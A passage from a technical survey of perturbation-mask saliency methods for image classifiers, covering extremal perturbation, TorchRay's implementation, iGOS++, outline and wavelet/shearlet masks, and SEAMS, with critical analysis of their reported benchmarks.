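Both masks are close to 0 on the evidence. The first term removes the region that *m*₁ marks, and the second keeps only the region that *m*₂ marks. The final explanation is the product *m*₁*m*₂, which is close to 0 wherever either mask is and so combines the two regions. The last two scores test this combined region both ways, by removing it and by keeping only it. As in I-GOS, integrated gradients supply the direction for optimizing the scores.

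Khorram and colleagues also change the smoothness penalty. They use a "bilateral" total variation, which penalizes a jump in the mask less where the photograph has a sharp edge. The mask can then follow thin parts, such as an insect's legs, without a large penalty. But the photograph now directly influences the mask's shape, so a neat fit to an object's outline is no longer evidence that the network uses the outline.

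Li reports that iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% for masks of 28 by 28 and 224 by 224 cells, and from 66% to 73% for masks of 7 by 7. Some improvement is expected because iGOS++ optimizes insertion and its predecessor did not. Khorram and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a practical test. They applied iGOS++ to a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest x-rays and found that the network sometimes relied on characters printed on the images. Cleaning the data improved the network's precision and recall.

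### Replacing the area weight with a schedule

All these methods still need an area weight. Extremal perturbation replaces the weight with a fixed area that the user has to choose in advance. *Saliency as a Schedule* (Singh and Namboodiri, 2024) avoids both choices by optimizing masks of every area at once.

Their search learns one number per pixel, which ranks the pixels by importance. At every step it smooths these numbers to get a map *q*, and turns the map into 20 masks:

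*m*ₖ = sigmoid(*q* − *t*ₖ)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the threshold *t*ₖ keeps more pixels, and the method solves for the thresholds that make the masks cover 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 100% of the image. It measures a mask's size by the sum of its squared values. For preservation, the loss is minus the sum of the class scores on all 20 composites. Important pixels should come early in the ranking because they then appear in more of the masks. Keeping every pixel gives no advantage, since the full image is always one of the 20 composites.

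The masks are nested, so every pixel in the 5% mask is also in the 10% mask. This makes the result easy to read as a ranking, but it rules out some correct answers. For example, one small patch of an object may be the best evidence that fits in 5% of the image, while two other patches work better together and need 10%. Separate searches could find both answers, but nested masks can't include both, because the 10% mask would have to contain the first patch and would have no room for the other two.

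Singh and Namboodiri tested the method on three datasets of small images, with two networks each. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, their method scored 0.615, against 0.469 for the best alternative, guided backpropagation. With ResNet8 on MNIST's handwritten digits, it scored slightly lower than the best alternative, 0.463 against 0.476. The training objective closely resembles the test because both add up scores over masks of increasing area, although the test replaced the missing pixels differently.

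None of the alternatives in these tests was a learned mask. Singh and Namboodiri compared their method with iGOS++ and extremal perturbation only by showing example pictures from ImageNet, so it is unclear whether dropping the area weight gives better masks or only reduces tuning. The user still has to set the amount of smoothing and pick a cut-off in the ranking to get a region.

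## Fixing the mask's area in advance

An area weight is hard to choose because it converts between quantities with different units. A raw class score is on whatever scale the network learned in training, area is a share of the picture, and smoothness is a sum of differences between neighbouring cells. Fong and colleagues call these "not commensurate" and say there is no clear way to compare masks learned with different weights.

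Suppose a mask covering the whole picture incurs a penalty of 20 points of raw score, so enlarging a mask from 10% to 20% of the picture adds 2 points to the penalty. In a photograph with an original score of 30, the larger mask raises the score from 24 to 28, so the search accepts it. In another photograph, with an original score of 10, the larger mask raises the score from 8 to 9.5, so the search rejects it, even though this enlargement would have recovered a larger share of the original score (15% against 13%). A user comparing the two masks might wrongly conclude that the second photograph has more compact evidence.

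Extremal perturbation avoids this by fixing the area before the search. For a picture with *n* pixels and a set *M* of sufficiently smooth masks, it looks for

*m*ₐ = the mask in *M* with Σ*m*ᵢ = *a*·*n* that maximizes *f*(*z*(*m*))

This is the preservation version. The deletion version looks for the region of area *a* whose removal lowers the score most. Doubling all of a network's scores would change the best mask under a weighted penalty but not *m*ₐ, because the same mask still scores highest.

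To get a single region, the user chooses a threshold *f*₀ and finds the smallest area that reaches it:

*a*\* = min{*a* : *f*(*z*(*m*ₐ)) ≥ *f*₀}

Fong and colleagues set *f*₀ to the score of the original photograph and tried areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* shows *a*\* for 58 photographs. *a*\* was 5% for three photographs, 10% for 17, 20% for 27, and 40% or more for the other 11.

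### The sorted-mask penalty

Gradient descent needs mask values that can vary between 0 and 1, which makes an exact area hard to impose. Penalizing the average value would not work, because a mask of 0.3 everywhere averages 0.3 without selecting anything. Counting the values close to 1 would need an extra setting to define "close".

Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a reference list. For area *a*, the reference *r*ₐ contains (1 − *a*)·*n* zeros followed by *a*·*n* ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences:

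*R*ₐ(*m*) = Σ(sorted *m*ᵢ − *r*ₐ,ᵢ)²

The table shows the calculation for two masks of ten pixels with *a* = 0.3.

| | | | | | | | | | | | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Sorted mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.31 |
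| Uniform mask | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
| Squared difference | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2.10 |

The uniform mask has exactly the right average, but its penalty is almost seven times as large. The penalty is zero only for a mask with three ones and seven zeros, so it both controls the area and pushes every value towards 0 or 1.

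The penalty does not determine which pixels the mask keeps. It pushes the pixel at 0.4 down, because that pixel is in seventh place, where the reference is 0, and it pushes the pixel at 0.7 up. If keeping the 0.4 pixel would improve the score enough, that pixel can still overtake the other, and the penalty then pushes each in the opposite direction. Overtaking becomes much harder once the values are close to 0 and 1, so early choices tend to last.

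The full objective is to maximize *f*(*z*(*m*)) − λ·*R*ₐ(*m*). This brings back a weight, λ, but Fong and colleagues make it as large as the computation allows, so that the mask has to match the chosen area almost exactly. They expect the precise value of λ to make little difference.

However, the penalty never quite reaches zero, because a smooth mask has intermediate values along its outline, and a longer outline has more of them. Four squares of 50 by 50 pixels have the same area as one square of 100 by 100 but twice the outline, so they leave roughly twice the penalty. Fong and colleagues welcome this because it favours compact masks. It also means that the search still trades score against shape, at a rate that depends on λ.

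### Smoothing a mask without fading it

The set *M* must exclude the scattered patterns that produce adversarial artifacts. The usual way to smooth a mask is to replace each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors, but this also fades small regions. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, a single 1 in a row of zeros becomes 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, so no pixel is fully kept.

Max-convolution takes the largest weighted value instead of the average. If *m̄* is a rough mask and *k* is a kernel that equals 1 at its centre and decreases with distance, the smooth mask is

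*m*(*u*) = max over *v* of *k*(*u* − *v*)·*m̄*(*v*)

With kernel values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, a single 1 in the rough mask becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5. Each value in the rough mask acts like a soft-edged disc, and each pixel of the final mask takes the highest value that any disc has there.

Fong and colleagues also prove a Lipschitz guarantee: the mask produced by max-convolution can't change faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel does. Moving from one pixel to the next changes each disc's contribution by at most the kernel's steepest slope, so the largest contribution can't change by more than that either. Max-convolution therefore makes jagged masks impossible, whereas a total variation penalty still allows them if they improve the score enough.

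An exact maximum sends the gradient only to the winning disc, so nearby discs can't learn from that pixel. The search therefore uses a smooth maximum:

smax(*v*₁, *v*₂, …) = Σ*v*ᵢ·exp(*v*ᵢ/*T*) / Σexp(*v*ᵢ/*T*)

A very small *T* gives the maximum and a very large one gives the average. Fong and colleagues set 1/*T* to about 20. For two discs contributing 1.0 and 0.9, the weights are 88% and 12%, and the result is 0.988. The proof applies to the exact maximum, so the guarantee holds only approximately for the smooth version.

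### The blur pyramid and the search

As in the 2017 method, the mask value sets the width of the blur at each pixel. Computing a different blur for every pixel at every step would be slow, so the program prepares a "perturbation pyramid", a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the photograph, and interpolates between them. With eight copies and a maximum blur width of 20 pixels, a mask value of 0.5 gives an equal mix of the copies with blur widths of 8.6 and 11.4 pixels.

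Fong and colleagues released their program as part of a software library called TorchRay. According to Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the search for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels works as follows:

1. Create a rough mask of 32 by 32 values, one for every seven pixels in each direction, and set them all to 1.
2. Turn the rough mask into a full-size smooth mask with the smooth maximum.
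3. Use the smooth mask and the pyramid to make the composite, and flip it left to right on every other step.
4. Run the network and read the raw score of the target class.
5. Sort the mask values, compute the area penalty, and calculate the gradient of the score minus the weighted penalty.
6. Update the rough mask with a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, which carries over part of the previous steps' movement.
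7. Increase the penalty weight by 0.35% and return to step 2, for 800 steps in all.

The paper describes a slightly different run, with 1,600 steps and a penalty weight that starts at 300 and doubles twice. The code's weight also starts at 300 but ends at about 4,900. The code averages the squared differences instead of summing them, so exceeding the area by 1% adds a penalty equal to 3 points of raw score at the start and 49 at the end. The low initial penalty lets the search explore before the area constraint becomes strict.

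The kernel also differs between the paper and the code. The paper's formula lacks a minus sign, so the printed kernel grows with distance. The code uses exp(−2·max(0, *d*/21 − 0.5)²), where *d* is the distance in pixels. A single disc is therefore flat for about 10 pixels from its centre and falls to half its height at 23 pixels. The part above half height covers about 3% of the photograph, so a mask with an area of 5% has room for little more than one disc. The defaults can't isolate a bird's eye in a photograph of this size unless the eye is unusually large.

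TorchRay also measures the area on a larger canvas that includes a margin around the photograph. For a photograph of this size, the canvas is 260 by 260 pixels, and 10% of it is 6,760 pixels, or 13.5% of the photograph. A region that lies entirely inside the photograph can therefore be about a third larger than the user requested. Anyone who reports an area should measure it on the final mask. Facebook archived the library in September 2021, so these details are unlikely to change.

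### The 2019 experiments

In side-by-side pictures, extremal masks picked out several separate objects of the same class, while the 2017 masks always formed one connected region and sometimes missed the object or looked speckled. Fong and colleagues attribute the single regions to the 2017 method's smoothness penalty and the instability to the trade-off between its penalties. The comparison is weak evidence for either explanation because the extremal masks explain VGG16 and the 2017 masks explain GoogLeNet. The 2017 method also starts its search from a single central circle, which may make a single region more likely.

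The main numerical results come from the pointing game. An extremal mask has no single strongest point, so Fong and colleagues added up the masks for four small areas, blurred the sum, and took its highest point. Facebook's version of the test allows the point to miss the object by up to 15 pixels. The table shows the percentage of hits on the photo collections PASCAL VOC and COCO. The method RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the score it preserves.

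| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal, preservation | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| Extremal, hybrid | 88.7 | 86.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |

Extremal perturbation beats Grad-CAM on VOC with VGG16 but loses the other three comparisons, even though Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass. The hybrid results come from the conference version of Fong and colleagues' paper, and the preservation results, averaged over three runs, come from a later revision. The two sets of results differ by 2.6 points on VOC with ResNet-50, which is more than the gap between extremal perturbation and Grad-CAM in the later revision. The results show that the masks usually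 fall on or near the right object, but they don't establish that extremal perturbation is the better method.

Later tests by other groups also gave mixed results. Byra and Skibbe measured how much of each mask lay inside the object on their 752 ImageNet photographs. The average was 0.63 for extremal perturbation and 0.58 for Grad-CAM. Karimzadeh and colleagues compared five methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. Extremal masks for ResNet-50 did best, with 81% of their total weight inside the annotated object, but the figure was only 51% on 100 COCO photographs. They also tested whether removing highly rated regions lowered the prediction more, and found almost no correlation for either ResNet-50 (0.09) or DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels (−0.05).

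### Randomizing the network's weights

Fong and colleagues also ran the weight-randomization check described earlier. They replaced the weights of VGG16 with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and repeated the search with the hybrid objective. They show results for photographs of a junco (a small bird), corn and an Irish terrier.

The masks looked random only once the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. Fong and colleagues explain that when only the last few layers are random, the "junco" output computes an arbitrary combination of features from the convolutional layers, which still respond to objects. The search maximizes this output and still finds the region where the features are strongest.

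The masks therefore depend on the learned weights, though the evidence is a few pictures without measurements. The test also shows that an output no longer related to juncos can still produce a mask on the junco, so a mask that covers the object is weak evidence that the network learned the right features for the class.

### Does the score rise with the area?

Fong and colleagues expected extremal masks to score higher as their area grew, because a larger mask shows the network more evidence. They tested this for all areas below *a*\*, and it held for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images. They conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily.

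The test is easier to pass than it sounds. If it used the same six areas as the other experiments, images with an *a*\* of 5% or 10% pass automatically, because they have at most one smaller area and so nothing to compare. These images make up 20 of the 58 examples in the supplement. If the proportion is similar in the whole collection, about 2.4% of the images that could fail did so, compared with 1.55% of all images. For another 27 of the 58, the test makes only one comparison, between 5% and 10%. The result is still consistent with steady accumulation, but the test doesn't cover areas above *a*\*, where the score may fall as the mask grows.

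### Is there really no smaller mask?

By definition, no mask smaller than *a*\* reaches the threshold. Fong and colleagues argue that a single extremal mask therefore provides information about a whole family of edits. The argument is valid, but a practical search meets its conditions only approximately.

The claim covers only masks in the smooth set *M*. A scattered mask might reach the threshold with a much smaller area, perhaps because it forms an adversarial pattern or because the network uses several small details. With TorchRay's default kernel, even a compact region can be too small to belong to *M*. The claim also applies only to the perturbation operator used, here a blur of up to 20 pixels.

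The search must also have found the best mask at every smaller area, and gradient descent can't guarantee that. Shitole and colleagues provide indirect evidence that gradient-based methods overlook small sufficient regions. Ten patches chosen from Grad-CAM or I-GOS heatmaps were sufficient for only about 50% of images, compared with 80% for their systematic search. They didn't test extremal perturbation, which optimizes preservation directly and may do better.

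Trędowicz and colleagues did test it, on two vision transformers. They kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and replaced the rest with estimates from neighbouring pixels, plus some noise.

| Method | Class probability, ViT-B/16 | Class probability, DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 23.7% | 26.2% |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 45.1% |
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 76.3% |

SEAMS and extremal perturbation each ran the network 6,000 times per image, which took extremal perturbation about 40 seconds. Under these conditions, much better selections of 10% of the image exist. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, since SEAMS can choose individual pixels and the test doesn't use blur, but it shows that the guarantee implies little about smaller masks in general. Trędowicz and colleagues also designed SEAMS, so an independent comparison would be useful.

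The reported *a*\* is also imprecise because the search tries only the areas on a list. If it tries 10% and then 20%, a reported *a*\* of 20% means that a 10% mask failed and a 20% mask succeeded, but a 12% mask might have been enough.

A mask that meets the threshold may still change the predicted label, because the threshold applies only to the target class's raw score. For example, a composite could match the original porcupine score of 20 while the "hedgehog" score rises to 22. TorchRay uses the plain score by default, but it also offers a "contrastive reward" that accounts for competing classes by subtracting the highest score among them.

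Fong and colleagues' method removes the two weights that caused the most trouble in 2017. The region it finds can still change with the kernel width, maximum blur, penalty schedule, threshold and list of areas, even though they write that the method removes all tunable hyperparameters from the optimization.

### Why masks of different areas need not nest

The search for each area uses its own rough mask and is independent of the others, so the 10% mask need not contain the 5% mask. In the previous section's example, where one patch is best at 5% but two others work better together at 10%, separate searches can find the best mask for each area.

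Byra and Skibbe observed such jumps in real photographs, where extremal masks of successive sizes sometimes selected different regions. They also found that the masks' actual size followed the requested size less consistently than with their own method. Their method uses a small network that takes the area as an input, which links the masks to each other.

A jump can mean that the best small region isn't part of the best larger one. It can also mean that two regions are almost equally good, or that one of the searches stopped at a poor solution. Fong and colleagues describe larger masks as revealing the image "in order of decreasing importance", which is accurate only when each mask contains the smaller ones. Many of their examples do grow this way, such as a mask that starts on a banjo's fretboard and covers more of the instrument as its area increases.

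### Reading an area sweep

An area sweep repeats the search at several mask areas and plots the score against the area. Unlike a single mask, the plot shows how quickly the evidence accumulates as the area grows. The table gives an invented example for a photograph that scores 20 when intact and 4 when fully blurred.

| Area | Only the region kept | Random region kept | Only the region blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
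| 5% | 9 | 4.5 | 17 |
| 10% | 16 | 5 | 14 |
| 20% | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| 40% | 22 | 11 | 4 |

With the original score as the threshold, *a*\* is 20%. If 80% of that score is enough, *a*\* falls to 10%. Because *a*\* depends so much on the threshold, it makes sense to report the whole curve, or *a*\* for at least two thresholds. It also helps to subtract the score of the fully blurred image, as Fong and colleagues do in their charts. The 10% mask then recovers (16 − 4)/(20 − 4) = 75% of the score that the blur removed.

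The random regions show how much of the score comes from area alone. Karimzadeh and colleagues include randomly placed circles as this baseline in their sweep. In the example, the selected region has a large advantage at 10%. At 40%, a random region already recovers almost half of the lost score, so a high score for the mask is less informative.

The last column helps detect redundant evidence. Keeping the 10% region gives a score of 16, but blurring it still leaves a score of 14, so the rest of the picture must contain enough evidence for a fairly high score. Blurring the 20% region reduces the score to almost zero. In the real porcupine photograph, blurring the selected 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

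A score above the original, like the 21 in the table, suggests that the hidden part of the photograph was counting against the class, although the blur itself might also have raised the score. A drop in the score as the area grows is more suspicious. The larger mask may have to include content that counts against the class, but the search for the larger area may also have failed. Repeating that search from a different starting mask is a simple test, and a higher score would show that the original search had missed a better region.

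## Restricting the shape of the mask

Fixing the mask's area does not restrict its shape, so extremal perturbation still needs a smoothing step to rule out scattered patterns. Several methods instead represent the mask in a form that cannot easily produce such patterns. For example, they generate it with a small network, draw it as an outline, or select edges and textures instead of pixels.

| What the search adjusts | Adjustable numbers | What it can't easily produce |
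|---|---|---|
| A coordinate network | over 260,000 | abrupt changes in the mask |
| An outline around a centre | 13 | holes, thin shapes, separate pieces |
| Wavelet coefficients | 65,536 | edges that the photograph lacks |
| Shearlet coefficients | 3.2 million | edges that the photograph lacks |
| SEAMS pixel values | 50,177 | no shape is ruled out |

Which masks the search can reach easily matters more than how many numbers describe a mask. As the second column shows, the coordinate network has about five times as many weights as a 224 by 224 photograph has pixels, yet its masks are smooth.

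### Coordinate networks

Byra and Skibbe's mask network takes a pixel's horizontal position, its vertical position and the requested area, and outputs the mask value for that pixel. Running it on every position produces the whole mask. The network has five hidden layers of 256 units. Networks of this kind are slow to learn fine detail, so Byra and Skibbe first convert the inputs into sine and cosine waves of six frequencies. They also smooth the output with a filter like the one in extremal perturbation.

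The search minimizes

−*f*(*z*(*m*)) + *R*ₐ(*m*)

where *f* is the class probability and *R*ₐ is the sorted-mask penalty from the previous section, averaged over the pixels. This makes the area negotiable. A mask can exceed its area by 5% of the picture if that raises the probability by more than 0.05.

Each of the 4,000 training steps uses a random area between 2.5% and 20%, so one run produces masks for the whole range. Byra and Skibbe then try 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and keep the smallest mask that reaches a chosen probability.

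Because the output changes gradually with the area, the 10% mask usually resembles the 9% mask. This makes it easy to follow how the evidence grows. But if the best small region isn't part of the best larger one, the masks in between are compromises that may be worse than either.

The table shows the average precision, with hit rates in brackets, for ResNet-50 classifiers on two collections.

| Method | ImageNet, 752 images | VOC, 2,230 difficult images |
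|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.36 (28%) | 0.39 (37%) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 (60%) | 0.38 (37%) |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.63 (71%) | 0.46 (47%) |
| Coordinate network | 0.68 (73%) | 0.44 (44%) |

The difference between the last two methods on VOC is not statistically significant. VOC also marks objects only with boxes, so its precision scores are rougher. On both datasets, precision favours small masks, which fit inside an object more easily.

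Training takes about three minutes per image on a fast graphics card. Byra and Skibbe acknowledge that people may distrust an explanation that comes from a second black box. But anyone can test the mask on the original classifier, so the more practical drawbacks are the training time and the masks' dependence on random starting weights.

### Outlines around a centre

Karimzadeh and colleagues reduce the mask to a single outline. The search adjusts a centre point and the distance from that point to the outline in every direction. In direction θ, the distance is

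*r*(θ) = *r*₀ + *s*·tanh(Σ[*a*ₖ·cos(*k*θ) + *b*ₖ·sin(*k*θ)]), for *k* = 1 to *K*

The first term gives a circle, and the waves push its edge in and out. The tanh function limits its output to between −1 and 1, and *s* is set so that the distance stays between 5% and 50% of the picture's width. The mask takes 2*K* + 3 numbers, with two for the centre, one for the circle and two for each of the *K* waves. The default of five waves gives 13 numbers.

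A pixel at distance ρ from the centre gets the mask value

*m* = 1/(1 + exp(−τ·(*r*(θ) − ρ)))

The paper's formula omits the first minus sign, and this would put the zeros inside the outline. The sharpness τ rises from 1 towards 100 during the search. At the start, the mask's values fall gradually from 0.62 in the middle of the picture to 0.29 in the corners, so every pixel influences the gradient and the outline can move towards a distant object. By the end, nearly every pixel is on or off.

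The loss is a hybrid objective that uses embeddings instead of a class score:

−cos(*e*₁, *e*₀) + cos(*e*₂, *e*₀) + λ·area + a penalty on rapid waves

Here *e*₀ is the embedding of the original photograph, *e*₁ the embedding with only the region kept, and *e*₂ the embedding with the region blurred. The cosine equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The loss doesn't include a class, so a photograph of a dog and a ball gets the same mask whichever label the user wants to explain.

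The area weight adjusts itself during the search:

λ = min(5, 1/(1 − cos(*e*₁, *e*₀)))

It is 1 when the kept region preserves nothing and 5 when the similarity is 0.8, so the pressure to shrink the region becomes strong only once the similarity is high.

The table compares the outlines' results with those for extremal masks from the previous section. Faithfulness is the correlation between a region's rating and how much the prediction drops when that region is removed.

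| | ResNet-50, outline | ResNet-50, extremal | DINO, outline | DINO, extremal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask inside object, ImageNet | 78% | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Mask inside object, COCO | 60% | 51% | 65% | 54% |
| Faithfulness, main text | 0.050 | 0.091 | 0.045 | −0.052 |
| Faithfulness, appendix | 0.050 | 0.091 | −0.033 | 0.010 |

The extremal masks were more faithful on ResNet-50, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On DINO, the outlines did better than the extremal masks in the main text but worse in the appendix. The appendix's intervals for both DINO results include zero, so the experiment doesn't support the paper's claim that the outlines remain faithful on this network.

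The search involves only 13 numbers, but it still took 8.6 seconds per image, compared with 6.1 for extremal perturbation, because each step has to run the network on the edited images.

A straight line from the centre to any point in the region must stay inside the region, which rules out holes and deep notches. Long, thin objects are also difficult to fit. For a pencil ten times as long as it is wide, the distance from the centre to the edge halves within about 12 degrees of the tip. The fastest of five waves takes 36 degrees to go from peak to trough, so the outline tends to bulge into the background.

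Several outlines can cover separate objects, and each pixel takes the highest value that any outline gives it. The user has to choose how many outlines to use, and Karimzadeh and colleagues show a case where four failed to cover the objects.

### When the outline itself is the artifact

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, use a more flexible outline. Waves control the horizontal and vertical position of a point as it travels around the boundary, so the region doesn't have to be visible from a centre. To decide which pixels are inside, the program counts how many times the boundary winds around each one. The preservation search minimizes

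−log *f*(*x*·*m*) + λ·(average of *m*) + a penalty on spiky shapes

and paints everything outside the outline black. On ResNet-50, the flame and wick of a candle were enough for the correct label, with only 1.68% of the picture visible.

However, Wang and colleagues found that an outline can produce a label by itself. They optimized plain silhouettes on a black background, with no photograph inside. The best silhouette for "ice bear" got a probability of 1.1% with 5 waves and 98.9% with 25. They repeated this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on seven networks. With more than 20 waves, the silhouettes produced the intended label over 96% of the time on most networks.

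Even a mask with very few adjustable numbers, such as a 25-wave outline with about 100, can contain an adversarial artifact. Some silhouettes looked like the object, including a fish for "tench", but a recognizable shape is just as misleading if it came from the search rather than the image. Wang and colleagues noticed that their masks had thin tails reaching into the background at 8 waves, and they recommend about 6.

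Deletion has the same problem. In a photograph of a person, covering part of the body with a white rectangle, ellipse, triangle or star left an object detector's confidence at 93% to 95%. An optimized white shape of similar area lowered it to 16%. The shape of the black patch might therefore have contributed to the change when Wang and colleagues blacked out a great white shark's teeth and fin and the label became "hammerhead".

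A simple way to test whether the outline alone produces the score is to fill the finished outline with a flat colour and run the network on it. If the class already scores highly, the mask provides little information about the photograph. Blurring the surroundings, as Karimzadeh and colleagues do, also makes the outline less visible.

### Removing edges and textures instead of pixels

All the masks so far keep or remove everything at a given place, so they can't separate a harp's strings from the child behind them. Wavelets make this possible by representing a picture as a sum of small patterns. Each pattern has its own position, size and direction, and a coefficient that gives its strength.

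The simplest version uses averages and differences. The average of a row of four pixels, (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2), is 0.5. The left half averages 0.8, which is 0.3 above the row's average, and the right half averages 0.2, which is 0.3 below. Within the left half, the first pixel is 0.1 above that half's average and the second is 0.1 below. The two pixels in the right half are equal, so their difference is 0. The four coefficients are therefore 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

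| | Resulting row |
|---|---|
| All coefficients kept | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Fine difference (0.1) removed | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Coarse difference (0.3) removed | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 |

Removing the fine coefficient erases the texture on the left but keeps the large step in the middle. Removing the coarse one does roughly the reverse.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, use this idea in a method called CartoonX. It learns one mask value per coefficient by minimizing

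average of (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*))² + λ·Σ*m*ᵢ

To make each composite *z*, the program replaces removed coefficients with random noise that has the same average and spread as the coefficients of the same size, then converts the result back into pixels. The search starts with every coefficient kept and takes 2,000 steps, using 64 noise samples per step.

The result is a simplified picture rather than a heatmap. A few coarse coefficients can cover a large area with a smooth blur, whereas sharp detail needs many fine ones. Any sharp detail that remains is therefore likely to matter to the classifier, but a blurred area may remain only because it takes few coefficients to keep. In a photograph labelled "basketball", the player and the basket stay recognizable while the crowd is blurred, so the classifier doesn't need the crowd's details.

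CartoonX has produced some striking pictures that seem to explain a classifier's mistakes. In one example, the classifier labelled a photo of a man holding a dog "diaper", and the simplified picture looks like a man holding a baby. But viewers who know the label may see it in an ambiguous blur, and Kolek and colleagues also show results that are hard to interpret.

The displayed picture also differs from the images the classifier received during the search. As *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) explains, the program makes the picture by applying the mask to a greyscale copy of the photograph. The search used colour images with noise in place of the removed coefficients. A user should run the classifier on the displayed picture before calling it sufficient.

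### Shearlets and invented edges

In the later work that introduced the hallucination score, Kolek and colleagues made two changes. They added a penalty on the total brightness of the masked picture, which removes blur that the classifier doesn't need. They also replaced wavelets with shearlets, which are long, thin patterns at many angles, so a few of them can describe an edge that would take many wavelets. This method, ShearletX, maximizes

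average of *f*(*z*) − λ₁·Σ*m*ᵢ − λ₂·(total brightness of the masked picture)

The version with wavelets is called WaveletX.

Kolek and colleagues proved that masking these coefficients can't create new edges in a continuous image. At an edge, the coefficients stay large as the patterns get smaller. Multiplying coefficients by mask values between 0 and 1 can't make them larger, so smooth areas stay smooth.

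This holds only approximately in a digital image, because there is a limit to how small its patterns can be. Removing both fine differences from the smooth ramp (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7), which has a step twice as large as any in the original. The effect is small in practice. On 500 photographs, ShearletX and WaveletX had moderately higher hallucination scores than smooth pixel masks, but far fewer extreme scores than unsmoothed pixel masks.

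The proof also covers only edges, not adversarial patterns in general. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of wavelet coefficients, just as it is of pixels, so dimming thousands of unhelpful coefficients by 10% can still raise the score. The noise and the two penalties make this less likely but don't rule it out.

In an example from Kolek and colleagues, ShearletX separated the harp from the child playing it, while the smooth methods covered both. ShearletX also preserved more of the class probability relative to the information it kept than smooth pixel masks did, on all three measures of information used. One of these measures is total brightness, which ShearletX explicitly minimizes, so its advantage on that measure is unsurprising.

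ShearletX took 54 seconds per image on a small classifier, compared with 8 for WaveletX and 12 for smooth pixel masks. It can also distort colours that the classifier doesn't need. Because the patterns overlap, the result has no clear boundary, so it can't show, for example, what percentage of the picture is enough.

### SEAMS

SEAMS, the preservation method of Trędowicz and colleagues, keeps a separate value for every pixel and doesn't restrict the mask's shape. It relies on competition between pixels and on random changes to the image.

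The search adjusts one unrestricted number per pixel, ℓᵢ, and one budget α between 0 and 1. It turns them into a mask in three steps:

1. Make every number positive: *u*ᵢ = log(1 + exp(ℓᵢ)).
2. Rescale the numbers so that their average is α.
3. Cut off anything above 1.

For example, five pixels with *u* = (4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) have an average of 1. With a budget of 0.3, rescaling gives (1.2, 0.15, 0.09, 0.03, 0.03), and the cut-off reduces the first value to 1. If the second pixel's *u* rises from 0.5 to 3, the mask becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02), so the mask values of all the other pixels fall.

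Trędowicz and colleagues attribute their nearly on/off masks to this competition, but the formula doesn't guarantee such masks. It also allows the uniform mask that the sorted-mask penalty rejects.

The composite has three parts:

*m*·*x* + *d*·(distorted copy) + (1 − *m* − *d*)·(blurred copy), with *d* = min(1 − *m*, α)

The distorted copy is the same photograph after random rotation, swirling, recolouring and cutting. It makes the search less likely to rely on colours and textures that survive the blur. Its share of each fully removed pixel depends on the budget. The share is a quarter at the starting budget of 0.25, but less than 2% at 0.017, the average final budget for a class probability, so the finished mask replaces removed pixels with almost pure blur.

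Each of the 2,000 steps uses four such composites, with the random cropping and recolouring described earlier. The loss is

average squared difference from the output on the unaltered photograph + 2α

For a class probability, reducing the budget by 0.01 lowers the penalty by 0.02, which offsets a drop in probability of up to about 0.14 from the original value. Embeddings have many more numbers, on a different scale, yet the weight stays at 2. This may partly explain why the embedding masks described earlier were so much larger than the class masks. SEAMS has only one penalty weight, but that weight still sets the trade-off between quantities in different units.

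The search takes about 40 seconds per image. Trędowicz and colleagues measured the overlap between masks as well as the correlations given earlier. Overlap is the number of pixels that both masks select divided by the number that at least one selects.

| Masks compared | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, different random seeds | 0.83–0.87 | 0.52–0.62 |
| ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.27–0.33 | 0.12–0.13 |
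| Trained weights and random weights | 0.28 | 0.04 |

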